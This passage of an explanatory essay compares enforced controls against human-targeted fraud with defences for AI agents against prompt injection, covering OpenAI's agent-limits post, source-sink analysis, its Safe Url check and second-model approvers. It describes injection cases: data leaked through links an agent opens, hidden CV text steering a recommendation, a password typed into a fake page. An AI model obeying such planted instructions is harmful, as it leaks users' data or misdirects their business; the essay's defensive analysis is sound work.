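Banks can sometimes stop a payment after it has left the victim's account. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how this works in the United States. The victim files a complaint, and if the case meets the criteria, a recovery team sends the details to the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. The team may also pursue money that has already moved to another account.

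In 2025, the recovery team handled 3,900 incidents at home and abroad, in which fraudsters tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. In one case, home buyers had sent over $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their attorneys. Their real attorneys contacted the receiving bank without success, but when the recovery team contacted it, the bank still had the full amount.

The 58% applies only to the cases the team took on, which included other frauds besides business email compromise, and frozen money may not be returned. Even if all of it had belonged to victims of business email compromise, it would have covered only about 22% of their reported losses, which came to about $3 billion. Recovery also works only for harm that someone can reverse, so it can't help once a stranger has read a list of employees' home addresses.

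### Known ranks and enforced rules

The three Cloudflare employees presumably knew that a stranger had no right to their passwords, but knowing this didn't help them because they mistook his page for their employer's. The login system still kept him out, because its rule for granting access didn't depend on what the employees believed.

A company's chain of authority can be a rule that employees learn or one that its systems enforce. Suppose only the finance director may order transfers above $50,000. If the clerk has only been taught this rule, anyone who convinces her that he is the director can order one. But the payment system could instead refuse any such transfer until the director approves it from his own account with his own security key. A convincing email would then, at worst, create a request waiting for his approval. The regulation in Hofling's experiment was a learned rule, since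 only the nurses' own judgement kept them from acting on a telephone order.

The human evidence is therefore a good reason not to rely on employees simply knowing whose instructions take priority, though it doesn't count against rules that a payment or login system enforces. The instruction hierarchy that developers train into a model is like the employees' knowledge, because following it still depends on the same model that reads the attacker's email, however well that model has learned it.

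Enforced rules also have a weakness, because somebody must be able to change them. An employee has to add new suppliers, raise limits and replace lost keys, and a fraudster can try to deceive that employee instead. The company is still better off, because such requests are fewer than ordinary payments and it can take longer to check each one.

### OpenAI's limits around an agent

In a March 2026 post, OpenAI applies this thinking to agents and says it wants to limit what a successful attack can do. It argues against relying on filters, sometimes called AI firewalls, that classify incoming text as hostile or harmless, because fully developed attacks usually get past them.

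In OpenAI's example of the customer-service employee, software that applies fixed rules limits how much he can refund to a customer and flags possible phishing emails, so his employer doesn't rely on his judgement alone. OpenAI recommends that anyone connecting a model to other software ask what controls a human employee would have in the same position, and then build those.

OpenAI combines this with a method from conventional security called source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances). For an agent, the source might be an email from a stranger and the sink might be the ability to open a web link. Opening a link can leak information because the agent can include an employee's name and address in the link, and the attacker's server records every link requested from it. An engineer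 who can't make the agent ignore all hostile emails can still add safeguards to link opening.

Most attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to send private information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI reports that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it built a check called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information the assistant learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. The check then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. It also covers pages and bookmarks that the browser agent opens, and searches by OpenAI's research agent. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a closed environment that asks for the user's consent if they try to communicate unexpectedly.

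The post gives no figures for how many leaks the check catches or how often it interrupts harmless work. Its argument doesn't depend on an exact comparison with employees, because a cap on refunds limits the loss whether the customer has fooled a person or a model.

### Where the limits stop helping

Secure logins carry over less well than spending caps. They would help with an agent that types its user's password into a fake page, as 1Password's did. But in OpenAI's inbox example, the attacker doesn't need to log in, because the agent already has access to the account and he only has to get it to act for him.

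Fixed limits also can't prevent harm that the agent's permitted task allows. An agent that may refund up to $50 per customer can pay $50 to a liar. If the liar can pose as 2,000 customers, he can take $100,000 without exceeding the limit, and an agent that answers in seconds may not slow him down much. The company could cap total daily refunds, but once he had used up the cap, honest customers would go without refunds.

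Some harmful actions involve no money and send nothing to outsiders. An agent that sorts its user's mail must be able to mark messages as read, and in Gray Swan's competition the attacker's goal was to make it do so with a message about a contract deadline. An agent that screens job applicants must be able to recommend one. If hidden text in a CV persuades it to recommend the wrong person, no limit on its powers will prevent the mistake, because recommending someone is its job. Limits can rule out kinds of action and cap amounts, but they can't ensure that a permitted action is the right one in a particular case.

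Asking the user to confirm an action brings back human judgement, which can fail. A user who sees exactly what information the agent is about to send, and where, has better evidence than someone reading a phishing email. But a user who gets such requests all day may start approving them automatically. OpenAI's check prompts the user only when the agent is about to send out private information, which should keep the requests rare.

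If a company has a second agent approve the first one's actions, and the second is a copy of the same model reading the same email, the same text may well fool both. A second employee at least brings different experience and habits. Staff reports give early warning because some people notice what others miss, but if a text fools every copy of an agent, none of them will report it.

Having a second copy of a model check the first one's answers can still help. When Guo and colleagues did this with their trained model, attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks instead of 11.7%. If the checker had missed attacks at the same 11.7% rate, independently of the first copy, attackers would have succeeded on about 1.4%. This estimate is rough, because checking an answer is a different job from writing one and the attackers could adapt to both copies, but it suggests that the two copies' mistakes were far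 from independent.

A copy of the agent is more useful as an approver if it works from different evidence. For example, it could compare the payment with the supplier's bank details in the company's records, without reading the email. Most of the protection would then come from the records, and a few lines of ordinary software could make the same comparison.
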